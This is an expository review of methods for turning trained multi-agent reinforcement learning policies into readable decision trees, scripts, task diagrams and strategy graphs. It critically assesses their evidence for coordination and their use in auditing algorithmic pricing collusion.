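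$$w_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Big[\,Q_i(x, \pi_i(x), a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i})\Big]$$

In two invented situations, two guards each have two possible actions and share a reward of 10 if they succeed. The original guards both press the alarm button in one situation and both lift the box in the other.

| Situation | Condition for the reward | IVIPER weight | MAVIPER weight |
|---|---|---|---|
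| Alarm | At least one guard presses the button | 0 | 5 |
| Heavy box | Both guards lift | 10 | 5 |

IVIPER gives the alarm a weight of zero because the other guard is sure to press the button. Each tree can therefore ignore the button with no apparent loss, but if both do, nobody raises the alarm. MAVIPER also includes the case in which the other guard fails to press. Pressing is worth 10 in that case, so the average over the two cases is 5.

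The heavy box shows a drawback of averaging. Lifting is useful only when the other guard lifts too, so averaging halves the weight. If success required one exact combination of actions, the reduction would be much larger in a team with many members and many possible actions. MAVIPER's weights therefore protect backups well but can undervalue precise teamwork.

### Testing the trees as a team

The researchers tested both algorithms in three simple simulated worlds, in which agents move around a flat surface for 25 steps:

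- In *physical deception*, two defenders try to cover two targets at once. An adversary tries to reach the true target but doesn't know which one it is.
- In *cooperative navigation*, three agents try to cover three targets without colliding.
- In *predator-prey*, two slower predators chase two faster prey around obstacles.

The original agents were trained with MADDPG, a method in which each agent acts on its own observations but learns from a value estimate based on all agents' observations and actions. The extracted trees had at most six levels of questions. Each extraction method was run with 10 random seeds, and the resulting policies were tested over 100 episodes.

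They then measured performance in two ways. For the individual performance ratio, they replaced one agent with its tree, left the original networks in control of all the others, and divided the team's performance by that of the original team. For the joint performance ratio, they replaced every member of the team with a tree, kept any opponents original, and divided in the same way. A ratio of 1 means that the team performed as well as the original team.

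An original teammate can often make up for a tree's mistakes, so a tree can score well individually even if it can't work with other trees. If the individual ratios are high and the joint ratio is low, testing the trees one at a time has missed a failure of coordination.

In cooperative navigation, the extraction methods performed about equally well when only one agent used a tree, but MAVIPER did significantly better than every other method at every tree depth when all three agents used trees. At depths of four and six, IVIPER did no better than simple imitation, which fits a tree to recorded play without weights or further rounds.

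The gap was largest in physical deception. With trees of depth four, the defenders faced the original adversary and covered both targets in the following shares of episodes:

| Defenders | Success |
|---|---|
| Original networks | 90% |
| MAVIPER trees | 76% |
| IVIPER trees | 32% |
| Simple imitation trees | 26% |

The joint performance ratio is therefore about 0.84 for MAVIPER and 0.36 for IVIPER. At depth six, an IVIPER defender with an original teammate kept more than 75 percent of the original team's performance. The depths differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a tree could pass an individual test and still belong to a pair that usually fails.

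To find out why, the researchers looked at which inputs mattered most in the depth-four trees from five of the runs. In the MAVIPER pairs, each defender's tree usually relied on the position of a different target. In the IVIPER pairs, both trees relied mostly on the true target, which makes it hard for the defenders to cover both targets and may also help the adversary work out which one is real. IVIPER may have produced this overlap because the true target matters most to each defender when a competent teammate is already covering the other target.

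The published comparison of inputs covers the two sets of trees but not the original networks, so MAVIPER may have recovered the original defenders' division of labour or produced a different one that also works. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use the trees, but an auditor can't yet tell how the original agents coordinated.

The researchers also kept each pair of defenders fixed and trained a new adversary specifically to beat it. This adversary is an approximate best response, since training may not find the best possible policy. The MAVIPER pairs were the least exploitable at all three depths. Removing either the predictions or the new weights made MAVIPER worse, especially when both defenders used trees.

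MAVIPER's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In predator-prey, it was significantly better than IVIPER only for prey at depth two and predators at depth four. The comparison also depends on the measure used. In physical deception at depth six, MAVIPER had the highest success rate, but MAVIPER, IVIPER and simple imitation earned similar team rewards. The defenders' reward depends partly on how well the adversary plays, so a weak pair facing a strong adversary can score about as well as a strong pair.

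### A limit on the reward lost by a team

MAVIPER does not guarantee a limit on how much reward the finished trees will lose. *RGMDT* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tried to provide such a guarantee. For each of an agent's observations, the method lists the values of the available actions across the situations that the agent's teammates might be in. It then groups observations with similar lists, and each group leads to one leaf of the tree, where the agent takes a single action. If the same action is best for nearly every observation in a group, merging them loses little reward.

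The method grows the agents' trees in turn, one level at a time. Before extending one agent's tree, it recalculates the value of that agent's actions, assuming the other agents will follow their current trees. Each tree can therefore adapt to the simplifications already made in the others.

The main theorem limits the difference between the average reward *J* of the original policy *π*\* and that of the trees *T*:

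$$J(\pi^*) - J(T) \le O\!\left(n\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\log_2(L+1)-1}}\right)$$

The number of agents is *n*, $Q_{\max}$ is the size of the largest list of action values, and *L* is the maximum number of leaves in each tree. The average cosine distance between an observation's list and the centre of its group is *ε*, which is zero when all the lists in each group point in the same direction. The factor *n* appears because the proof replaces the agents with trees one at a time and adds up the losses. The *O* hides an unknown constant, so the theorem can't be used to calculate a numerical bound for a particular team.

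The part of the formula that depends on *L* is doubtful. Jingdi Chen and colleagues derive a limit proportional to $Q_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for one round of growth, then divide *ε* by the number of rounds without explaining why the loss should shrink with more rounds. Elsewhere in the paper, their limit rises with the number of leaves. They also concede in an appendix that cosine distance may not satisfy the triangle inequality, as a true distance must, but the proof doesn't seem to rely on this. The simpler limit, $n\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, is safer to use. Under it, the possible loss still grows with the size of the team and falls as the groups become more uniform.

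Separately extracted trees may also be unable to copy a team exactly, because the original policy in the theorem bases each agent's action on all the agents' observations, while each tree uses only its own agent's. If the best action for one robot depends on whether a door is open, but only its partner can see the door, no tree for the first robot, however large, could copy that choice. The product condition from earlier applies only if each surrogate receives all the information its agent used.

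The experiments still give useful evidence for building trees together. In a maze where the agents had to reach a goal at the same time, RGMDT completed the two-agent task with only two leaves per tree, while every other method, including MAVIPER, failed. RGMDT was also the only method to succeed with three agents and four leaves.

The researchers then removed parts of RGMDT to see which ones mattered:

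| Version | Task completed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | 41.95 |
| Ordinary tree-building method for the splits | No | 26.16 |
| No grouping by action values | No | 23.85 |
| Trees not grown in response to one another | No | 16.29 |

Removing the step in which each tree adapts to the others lowered performance the most. This is fairly direct evidence that joint extraction helps, because the comparison is between versions of the same method. But the task rewards the agents for arriving together, so it strongly favours methods that take teammates into account. The researchers also used only three to five random seeds.

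RGMDT's trees are harder to read than their size suggests. Each split in an ordinary tree compares one input with a threshold (for example, "is the target more than two metres away?"), while each split in RGMDT uses a weighted sum of all the inputs. When the researchers used an ordinary tree-building method for the splits, the average reward fell from 41.95 to 26.16 and the agents failed the task, so some of RGMDT's advantage with very few leaves comes from its more complicated splits.

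### Faster extraction and traffic lights

MAVIPER's other weakness is speed, since it has to predict the output of every tree as the trees grow. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, introduced HYDRAVIPER, which moves the coordination into the choice of training data. It gives each state a single weight for the whole team:

$$w_T(x) = \bar{Q}_T(x, \pi(x)) - \min_{a_T} \bar{Q}_T(x, a_T, \pi_{-T}(x))$$

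$\bar{Q}_T$ is the average of the team members' expected rewards. The weight is how much the team would lose if its members took the worst combination of actions $a_T$ while everyone outside the team acted as before. HYDRAVIPER would give both the alarm and the heavy box a weight of 10, so it gives weight to the case IVIPER misses without reducing the weight of precise teamwork.

The trees still play together to produce the training data, but HYDRAVIPER then fits each one separately. It also saves time by collecting more data in later rounds, when the trees are closer to their final form, and by using more of its test runs on the most promising sets of trees.

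The researchers tested HYDRAVIPER on two of the simulated worlds from the MAVIPER paper and on traffic-light control. The traffic tasks simulate three junctions in Cologne and seven in Ingolstadt, with one agent controlling each junction. All trees had a maximum depth of four, and each result below is an average over 10 random seeds. Higher numbers are better for physical deception, but lower numbers are better for the other tasks.

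| Task and measure | Original | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty | 122.67 | 160.87 | 144.35 | 144.48 |
| Physical deception, defenders' reward | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 |
| Cologne, queue length | 18.94 | 22.06 | 25.85 | 16.72 |
| Ingolstadt, queue length | 23.01 | 21.51 | 24.26 | 19.77 |

In cooperative navigation, building the trees together removed about 43 percent of the extra penalty that IVIPER's trees incurred compared with the original networks. HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER's performance in 206 seconds, while MAVIPER took 21,189 and IVIPER took 2,445. In physical deception, the differences between the three methods were small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers measured reward there rather than success, which may be why the large gap in the MAVIPER paper didn't reappear.

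In traffic, MAVIPER had the longest average queues of the three methods in both cities, even though it takes the other agents into account. Its margins of error overlapped with IVIPER's, however. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that MAVIPER's trees are better and more robust than IVIPER's, but this was not true at the traffic lights.

HYDRAVIPER did better than either method in both cities. To test the team weights, Rex Chen and colleagues replaced only those weights with IVIPER's. Performance fell in both cooperative navigation and Cologne, though the difference was less clear in Cologne because traffic varies so much between runs. Choosing the training data for the team as a whole can therefore be enough for coordination, even if the trees aren't grown together.

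Larger teams are still a problem, because the number of combinations of actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. For Ingolstadt, the researchers split the seven junctions into two groups of neighbours, which reduced the largest set of combinations from 1,944 to 72 and the running time by 20 percent, with no loss of performance. They believed that seven agents was the largest coordinated team used in this kind of work by 2025, but real cities have hundreds of traffic lights.

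A designer who wants a readable team can also avoid extraction and train the trees directly. *Cognition to Control* (2026) did this for a simulated team of three carriers moving a load. The team succeeded in 74.7 percent of trials with neural networks and 70.3 percent with trees. Each leaf held a formula for continuous movements instead of a single action, so these trees are harder to read than MAVIPER's. But the trees are the policy, so there is no copy that could differ from the original. This doesn't help an auditor who has to examine agents someone else has already trained.

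### Good performance is not the same as a faithful copy

The extraction papers mostly measure how well the trees perform. The *MAVIPER* paper explains that this is because the trees are meant to replace the networks. An auditor instead needs to know what the original agents would do, including their mistakes.

In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees outperformed the networks they were copying, as the Road Runner tree did in the Atari comparison. A city would benefit from the shorter queues, but an auditor who used the trees to describe the original networks could conclude that the networks coordinated better than they did.

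Some features of joint extraction make this kind of error more likely. MAVIPER drops data from situations where it predicts that too many trees will be wrong, so the finished trees may be least accurate where the original behaviour was hardest to copy. MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER also choose the final set of trees by performance, so if two sets were equally accurate, these methods would keep the one that coordinated better, whether or not the original agents coordinated that well.

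Matching the original agents' rewards doesn't solve the problem either. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) distinguishes between copying how much the agents earn and copying how much any of them could gain by changing its behaviour. If the range of possible rewards and changes is wide enough, a copy that always matches the possible gains also matches the earnings, but the reverse isn't true. Two surrogate sellers could therefore earn exactly what the originals earn but respond differently to a price cut.

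Matching how often each state occurs can be even less informative. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game with three states and two players who always receive the same reward. The original pair and a copied pair both spend a third of their time in each state, but choose different actions and move between the states differently. The original pair earns an average of 2/3 per step, while the copied pair loses 1 per step.

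Joint extraction is especially awkward for markets because the analyst must specify which agents form a team. Under MAVIPER, two competing sellers would each be a team of one, with no teammates' actions to predict. The *MAVIPER* paper notes that its two algorithms are the same for a team of one. The analyst could treat the sellers as a team, but HYDRAVIPER would then weight states by their combined profit and keep the trees that earned the most together. This could make the surrogates look collusive even if the original sellers did not collude.

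An auditor could avoid this by scoring the surrogates on how often their combined actions match those of the original agents, without rewarding high profits. As with a single agent, the test should cover forced changes as well as ordinary play. For two frozen sellers in the standard pricing simulation, the auditor could check all 225 states.

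## How can rules describe what a team does rather than what each member does?

Each tree describes one agent, even when an analyst builds several trees together. A reader has to compare the trees of MAVIPER's two defenders to see that they had divided the targets between them. Other methods start from recordings of the whole team and produce a script of joint moves, a diagram of who completed which task, or statements about the team that software can check.

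Rules that describe a whole team can show patterns that don't appear in any one agent's rules. But a pattern may recur because the task leaves the agents few alternatives, or because they share a habit. So finding one is weak evidence of coordination unless researchers compare the team with agents that don't coordinate.

### A script of joint moves

In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of trained teams into short, timed scripts. They froze each team's policies and recorded 1,000 episodes in each of four tasks. In Balance, three agents move a platform to carry a ball to a target. In Joint Passage, two agents must move in step to get past barriers. The other two tasks take place in the video game StarCraft II, where four tanks fight enemies on the way to one target in one task and through eight targets in the other.

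The method has five steps:

1. Store each moment of play as an event, which records who did what and when.
2. Put matching events into one category.
3. Store each episode as an ordered sequence of categories, and merge similar episodes.
4. Divide the stored episodes into time intervals and average the events in each interval to find the main actions.
5. Delete any action that fewer than two agents took, and join neighbouring intervals with the same actions.

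In Balance, this reduced 99,964 events to 3,883 categories and 1,000 episodes to 59. The script for the tanks with one target is short. The tanks move west, away from the enemy, then spread out north and south, move west again and advance east. They then fire together at enemy 1, followed by enemies 4, 2 and 3.

The method's last step makes the script readable but removes much of what an auditor would want to know. The script records how many agents took an action but not which ones, so it can't show a stable division of labour. In Joint Passage, which has only two agents, the rule deletes every action they didn't take together.

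Actions also often match by chance. If four tanks each picked one of four directions at random, at least two would match about 91 percent of the time ($1 - 4!/4^4 \approx 0.91$). Averaging over intervals removes some of these coincidences, but it would not remove matches caused by a habit the tanks share.

### What replaying the script can show

Wai and colleagues tested a script by having the agents follow it instead of their networks, in ten runs of 1,000 episodes. The moves they describe match the script for the tanks with one target. They also tried three altered versions of the script.

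| Version | Episodes won |
|---|---|
| Original networks | 93.7% |
| Script | 93.2% |
| One of the two spreading directions changed | 88.1% |
| Some tanks sent north during the second move west | 69.9% |
| No spreading | 19.8% |

Spreading out clearly matters for winning, but the script contains only times and actions, so a tank following it can't respond to its teammates. The result shows that a team can win this task without its members reacting to one another, but not whether the original tanks react.

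This is a known problem with StarCraft tests. *SMACv2* (2022) trained agents that could observe only their own identity number and the time. These agents did as well as fully informed ones in the easy scenarios of an earlier benchmark, and still won often in some of the hard ones. Wai and colleagues describe their StarCraft tasks as low in randomness, which suits a fixed script. Balance would be a harder test because its objects start in random places, but Wai and colleagues report a replay for only one task. A better test of coordination would force one tank to move differently and record whether the others adjust.

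The researchers also asked 31 people to watch ten StarCraft episodes, first without the explanations and then with them. On a five-point scale, the median ratings for the task with one target were 3.9 for clarity and 3.8 for both usefulness and satisfaction. For the task with eight targets, they were 4.0 for clarity, 3.9 for usefulness and 3.8 for satisfaction. These ratings show that people liked the scripts, but they don't show that people understood the team, because participants rated statements such as whether the explanation was accurate and didn't have to predict what the tanks would do.

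### Who did which task, and in what order

A timed script is less suitable when agents act at their own pace and see only their own surroundings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) instead describes each episode with a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows show which tasks came before which others.

Suppose robot 1 clears a door and then lifts a beam, robot 2 fetches a jack and then helps lift the same beam, and robot 3 puts out a fire. The algorithm goes through each robot's tasks in order. It labels a point for each task with the robot's name, creating the point if it doesn't exist yet, and draws an arrow from the robot's previous task. Finally, it deletes arrows that repeat an order already shown by a longer path. The beam has two names and two incoming arrows, from the door and the jack. The fire has no connection to the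 beam, because no robot did both tasks and the recordings have no common clock.

Boggess and colleagues prove that every diagram includes all of each agent's tasks and preserves their order. The proof covers one recorded episode, so it doesn't show that the agents would act in the same order in another episode.

The researchers also use sets of diagrams to answer three kinds of question:

- **When do these agents do this task?** The method compares points where the agents completed the task with points where they didn't, and finds a minimal logical formula that separates them. Conditions whose order is known appear as "must", and the rest as "may". The beam's answer could include the door as a "must" but the fire only as a "may".
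- **Why don't they do it here?** The method compares the user's situation with the successful cases and lists the conditions that are missing.
- **What do they do next?** The answer lists the tasks that directly follow, then those that might follow.

A "must" can still be misleading. If a fire always starts beside the robots' base, they may put it out first in every episode, and the method could list putting out the fire as a condition for lifting the beam. Only a test that changed the order could show whether the robots can lift the beam while the fire burns.

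For comparison, the researchers drew a separate graph of each agent's usual task sequences and displayed the graphs side by side. They warn that this can mislead, because each agent's most likely sequence may not belong to the team's most likely plan. An invented example with two rescue robots shows how badly it can go wrong:

| Share of episodes | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fights the fire | Rescues the victim |
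| 30% | Rescues the victim | Fights the fire |
| 30% | Rescues the victim | Stays at base |

Robot 1 rescues the victim in 60 percent of episodes and robot 2 does so in 40 percent, which makes it the most common task for each. Summarising each robot separately by its most common task would suggest that both go to the victim, which never happens. The error comes from summarising the robots before combining them. Exact copies of the two robots, run together, could still get the combinations right.

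In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 points on average, compared with 534 in the separate graphs. The comparison overstates the saving, because each diagram covers one episode and the graphs cover 100. All 100 diagrams were different, so picking the most frequent one, as the researchers suggest for predicting future behaviour, would have been arbitrary. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the "when" explanations contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones, which is too many to be useful.

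The diagrams did help people in smaller cases. In one study, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs. Another 21 people tried the explanations and did significantly better with them on all three kinds of question. These results are stronger evidence than the MEASE ratings because the researchers scored the answers.

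### Including the partner in the state

Another way to look for teamwork is to describe one agent and vary how much the description includes about its partner. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domenech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) did this with policy graphs for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup.

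A policy graph replaces the full state of the game with a few predicates, simple facts such as "the agent is holding an onion" or "the pot is cooking". The researchers ran the trained agents for 1,500 episodes in each of five kitchens and recorded which action each agent took in each state and which state came next. If an agent was in a given state 100 times and moved right 80 times, the graph gives that move a probability of 80 percent.

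The surrogate describes each state with ten predicates, two of which cover what the partner is holding and which direction it is in. Together the predicates allow 37,324,800 states, so the recordings missed most of them. In an unfamiliar state, the surrogate copies its behaviour from a recorded state that differs in one predicate, or acts at random if there isn't one.

To check the graphs, the researchers used them to choose actions in games with 500 random seeds. One version always took the most common action in a state, while the other chose actions in proportion to how often the agent had taken them. The first version scored higher than the original agents in two kitchens but broke down in another kitchen, where the cooks have to avoid blocking each other. The second version copied the agents more reliably.

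In most kitchens, the surrogates played adequately without any information about the partner. The exception was a divided kitchen, where neither cook can make soup alone and the surrogates needed the partner's direction to score well. This suggests that the original agents' choices depended on their partners, although the partner's position might also have been a proxy for something else, such as the soup's progress.

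### Verifying drones that communicate

A readable team model can also let software check statements about the team. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for five simulated drones searching a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. Nearby drones exchange messages chosen from 128 codes, which they learned to use in training.

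The researchers fitted a decision tree to each drone's recorded choices. Trees that used only the drone's raw observations matched 78.2 percent of choices. This rose to 89.4 percent after adding features such as distances, then to 94.7 percent with the messages and 97.9 percent with facts about the task. Each tree has about 1,800 questions, so it is mainly for software to read. For human auditors, the researchers suggest extracting the parts that deal with possible collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes each.

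They then used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a model with known rules and probabilities. Checking all five drones at once would involve too many states, so they checked each of the ten pairs and added the results:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide})$$

The sum is an upper limit if each pair's probability is correct. But each pair also reacts to the other three drones, which the researchers replaced with a statistical model based on 1,000 recorded runs.

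The calculated risk of a collision was 0.3 percent per episode, below the chosen limit of 1 percent. The trees met all five safety requirements and 16 of 18 requirements overall. Agents following the trees found all the targets in 43.8 percent of episodes, short of the required 50 percent, and their distances from the targets differed too rarely to meet the requirement for separate roles.

One of the passes looks wrong. The paper lists "at least three targets captured" as meeting its 70 percent requirement, but there are only three targets, and both requirements cover the same 200 steps. The result should therefore have been the same 43.8 percent, unless the two requirements count captures differently.

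The verification applies to a model made of the trees, an allowance for random errors, the statistical drones and random starting positions. It doesn't prove anything useful about the original networks. To extend the result to them, Farooq and Iqbal add the number of steps times the rate of disagreement to the calculated risk. With 200 steps and 2.1 percent disagreement, this adds 4.2 to a probability that can't exceed 1, so the limit is vacuous, as they acknowledge.

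They relied instead on 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks. Collisions occurred in 0.2 percent of these, close to the trees' 0.3 percent. The networks found all the targets in 48.2 percent of episodes, compared with 43.8 percent for the trees. The network simulations are good evidence about ordinary flights, but the researchers could have run them without any trees. The verification would be more valuable if an operator flew the drones with the trees instead of the networks.

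Even for the model, the safety margin is less secure than the paper claims. Farooq and Iqbal estimate an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each pair of drones. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, they add this up to 1.68 points and state that the total stays well below the 1 percent limit, but 1.68 points alone exceeds it. For five drones, the same sum gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1 percent, also above the limit. The true error may be much smaller, but their worst-case estimate doesn't guarantee safety.

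A team can also easily meet the requirements for cooperation by accident. One requirement is that a drone eventually changes its action after receiving a message, but a drone that ignored every message could meet it just by turning. Switching the messages off would show whether the team depends on them, but the paper reports no such test.

### Comparing teams with agents that don't coordinate

The MEASE, Hasse-diagram and drone studies don't compare their patterns with those of agents that act independently. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026, under review) makes this comparison. In its simulation, two predators hunt two prey on a small grid, and a single predator can catch prey. The researchers replaced trained predators with ones that acted at random, kept the same trained prey and measured what changed. A similar comparison with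 random policies is possible in pricing markets.

Their most informative measure is whether the pair achieves more than its members' separate contributions:

$$G = (c_{12}-c_{rr})-(c_{1r}-c_{rr})-(c_{r2}-c_{rr})$$

Here *c* is the number of captures per step, 1 and 2 are the trained predators, and *r* is a random one. Suppose two random predators make 2 captures in 100 steps, pairing either trained predator with a random one gives 6, and the trained pair makes 10. The trained pair makes 8 more captures than the random pair, but each member accounts for 4 of them, so *G* is zero. If the trained pair made 13 captures, the extra 3 would come from hunting together.

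On a 5-by-5 grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method and physical limits. But the pair outperformed its individual members in only two combinations, and both results disappeared when the predators always took their best moves. An observer who counted only joint catches could easily have mistaken them for emergent teamwork. In 21 combinations, the trained predators approached from opposite sides less often than random ones did. Atif and colleagues point out that two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce this pattern. On an 8-by-8 grid, the researchers found no coordination.

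The larger grid also produced a false sign of teamwork. When a predator rated several actions equally, one version of the program chose the first on its list, a move to the right. Both predators broke ties this way, so their moves were more closely related than those of predators that broke ties at random, but they gained nothing from hunting together. A method that looks for matching actions, such as MEASE, could wrongly identify this shared tie-breaking rule as a joint strategy.

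The measure can detect a real gain. When the two predators chose the best joint action from a shared table, they caught faster prey on the small grid in 23.7 steps instead of 40.8, and the pair outperformed its parts. The negative results come from small teams in a task that never requires teamwork, so they don't show that patterns in other teams are accidental.

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) compared tasks that require cooperation with tasks that don't. They described each action in Overcooked by the facts that must be true before it and the facts it changes. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action makes the second possible. They counted such a link as constructive if the onion ended up in a finished soup and the cooks hadn't just passed it back and forth.

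When people played with trained agents in a kitchen that required cooperation, the team's score had a correlation of 0.81 with its number of constructive links. In a kitchen where one cook could do everything, the correlation was only 0.19. The first correlation is high partly because a team in a divided kitchen can't make soup without passing things across, so more soup means more links. The kitchen where cooperation was optional is more informative about the agents. When copies of the same agent played together there, two kinds of agent both scored 120, but one pair averaged 10.23 constructive links and the other 1.82.

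## How does joining pricing rules into one map reveal collusion?

An analyst can query two frozen sellers in the standard pricing simulation for the price each would charge in each of its 225 states, for 450 queries in total. Drawing an arrow from each state to the pair of prices the sellers would charge there produces a strategy graph, a map of where play goes from any starting point if both sellers follow their policies.

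Each state has exactly one arrow leaving it, so play from any state eventually repeats. The state or cycle where play ends up is an attractor, and all the states that lead there form its basin. Neither appears in one seller's table of prices, because the next state depends on both sellers.

### A map with nine states

Suppose two sellers can each charge one of three prices: L, the competitive price; H, the monopoly price; or M, halfway between them. The state HL means that the first seller charged H in the last round and the second charged L. Both sellers follow a forgiving rule, which is to charge H if the last round was HH or LL, and L otherwise.

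- From HH, both charge H again, so play stays at HH.
- From LL, both charge H, so play moves to HH.
- From each of the other seven states, both charge L, so play moves to LL.

HH is therefore the only attractor. If the first seller cuts its price to M for a round, play goes from MH to LL and then back to HH. In the standard market, the cut raises the seller's profit from 0.337 to 0.410 in that round but lowers it to 0.223 in the next. With a discount factor of 0.95, the seller gains 0.073 and loses 0.109, so the cut is unprofitable.

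Three numbers describe the shape of this map. The attractor's in-degree is the number of arrows that enter it, which is 2, one from LL and one from HH itself. A state's betweenness is the number of states, including itself, whose path to the attractor passes through it. Outside the attractor, LL has the highest betweenness, at 8. The average path length is the mean number of steps to the attractor. HH is zero steps away, LL is one step away and the other seven states are two steps away, so the average is 15/9, about 1.67.

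If both sellers always charge L, all nine arrows point to LL. The in-degree of LL is 9, no state lies on another state's path, and the average path length is 8/9.

If the first seller keeps the forgiving rule but the second always charges L, play moves to HL after HH or LL, and to LL after HL or LH. It therefore alternates between HL and LL forever.

| Rules of the two sellers | Attractor | In-degree | Maximum betweenness | Average path | Profit index |
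|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forgiving | HH | 2 | 8 | 15/9 | 1.00 |
| Both always L | LL | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.00 |
| Forgiving, always L | HL and LL in turn | 4.5 | 1 | 7/9 | 0.09 |

The in-degree in the last row is an average over the two states in the cycle, which have 2 and 7 incoming arrows.

The first seller's policy is the same in the first and last rows, so a perfect surrogate of that seller would be the same too. A reader who studied only that surrogate couldn't tell whether buyers would pay the monopoly price or something close to the competitive one. As with the two coffee shops, though, separate surrogates are enough if they are exact in every state and the analyst runs them together.

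### Five measures from 101 known equilibria

Eschenbaum and Meylahn asked whether an auditor who doesn't know the competitive or monopoly price could detect collusion from the shape of the map. They started with the same three-price game, because researchers already know all of its Nash equilibria. Each seller has $3^9$ = 19,683 possible policies, which makes about 387 million pairs. As the discount factor varies, 101 distinct equilibria arise.

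A map can consist of several separate pieces, each with its own attractor. Eschenbaum and Meylahn look mainly at the largest piece. They call its set of states *V* and its attractor *A*, and write $\tau_A(u)$ for the number of steps from state *u* to the attractor. Their five measures are:

- **Maximum betweenness**, the largest number of return paths that pass through any one state outside *A*.
- **Attractor in-degree**, the average number of arrows entering each state of *A*.
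- **Average path length**, $\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u \in V}\tau_A(u)$.
- **Basin fraction**, the share of all states that belong to *V*.
- **Number of attractors** in the whole map.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn expected collusion to go with high betweenness, a low in-degree and long paths. A high price survives only if undercutting it leads to lower profits later, so play should pass through low prices before returning to the high price. Competitive sellers don't need to follow such a path. They also expected collusive maps to have a single large basin, since play has to return to the high price from most points in the map.

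The averages for the 101 equilibria fit these expectations:

| Measure | Competitive price (28) | Middle price (48) | Monopoly price (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1.00 | 5.33 | 7.52 |
| Attractor in-degree | 6.75 | 4.33 | 2.48 |
| Average path length | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.96 |
| Basin fraction | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Number of attractors | 2.21 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Across all 101 equilibria, maximum betweenness correlates at +0.94 with the profit version of the collusion index. Eschenbaum and Meylahn chose the measures by looking at these same equilibria, so this isn't an independent test.

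In 27 of the competitive group's 28 equilibria, the sellers can still hold a high price by threatening permanent punishment. An example is the unforgiving rule, "charge H if the last round was HH, otherwise charge L". If both sellers follow it, HH leads to itself and the other eight states lead to LL. The map splits into two pieces, and the larger one surrounds LL, with an in-degree of 8 and a maximum betweenness of 1. Two sellers that start at HH will charge the monopoly price forever, even though the in-degree and betweenness look competitive.

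Only one of the 101 equilibria has no high price anywhere, so they mostly show how to distinguish collusion that recovers after a price cut from collusion that doesn't. Studying the attractor with the highest price instead of the largest piece doesn't help, because no punishment path leads back to an isolated HH. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn tried this, the correlation for maximum betweenness fell from +0.94 to +0.02.

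### Tests on sellers that learned their prices

The stronger evidence comes from policies the researchers had not used to choose the measures. They trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers, each choosing among 15 prices, for a million rounds per pair. They varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.95 to get both competitive and collusive outcomes. The average profit index rose from 0.20 at the lowest discount factor to 0.65 at the highest.

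They also trained 600 pairs with a second algorithm, Decentralized Q-learning, in which each seller keeps its policy fixed for a long batch of rounds before revising it. According to *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024), this algorithm is of interest because researchers can prove that it converges, which they couldn't do for any of the algorithms already shown to collude. Each seller could choose from five prices, so each pair's map had 25 states.

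In a third test, the researchers rematched sellers from different pairs. Eschenbaum and Zahn had found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that collusion breaks down outside the environment where the sellers learned it. It broke down here too, with the average index falling from 0.65 in the original pairs to 0.14 in the 500 rematched ones.

The correlations with the profit index were:

| Measure | Q-learning, all pairs | Q-learning, discount factor 0.95 | Decentralized Q-learning | Original and rematched pairs |
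|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | +0.67 | +0.73 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Attractor in-degree | −0.67 | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.60 |
| Average path length | +0.57 | +0.24 | +0.55 | +0.18 |
| Basin fraction | +0.14 | +0.41 | +0.56 | +0.38 |
| Number of attractors | −0.13 | −0.51 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

Maximum betweenness is the most consistent measure. A correlation of 0.67 means a straight line through the data accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in the index ($0.67^2 \approx 0.45$). This is strong for a measure that uses neither prices nor profits, but it leaves too much variation unexplained to decide any individual case.

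The second column matters because pooling different discount factors can exaggerate a correlation. Changing the discount factor changes both the prices and the map, so a measure could correlate with the index across the whole sample but be of little use for comparing two similar markets. This seems to have happened with path length, whose correlation drops from +0.57 to +0.24 when the discount factor is held at 0.95. Betweenness correlates slightly more strongly at that setting than in the pooled sample.

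Some of these sellers may not have finished learning, because Eschenbaum and Meylahn stopped every session after a million rounds instead of waiting for the policies to settle. When they doubled the training time and allowed 21 prices, the average index at a discount factor of 0.95 rose to 0.86. The correlations weakened to +0.60 for betweenness and −0.35 for in-degree. Eschenbaum and Meylahn attribute this to almost all of these pairs colluding, which left little variation to explain.

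Bottlenecks were extreme in the most collusive pairs. At a discount factor of 0.95, among pairs with an index above 0.8, the median maximum betweenness was 223 out of a possible 224. In a typical pair of this kind, almost every state leads back to the high price through the same state.

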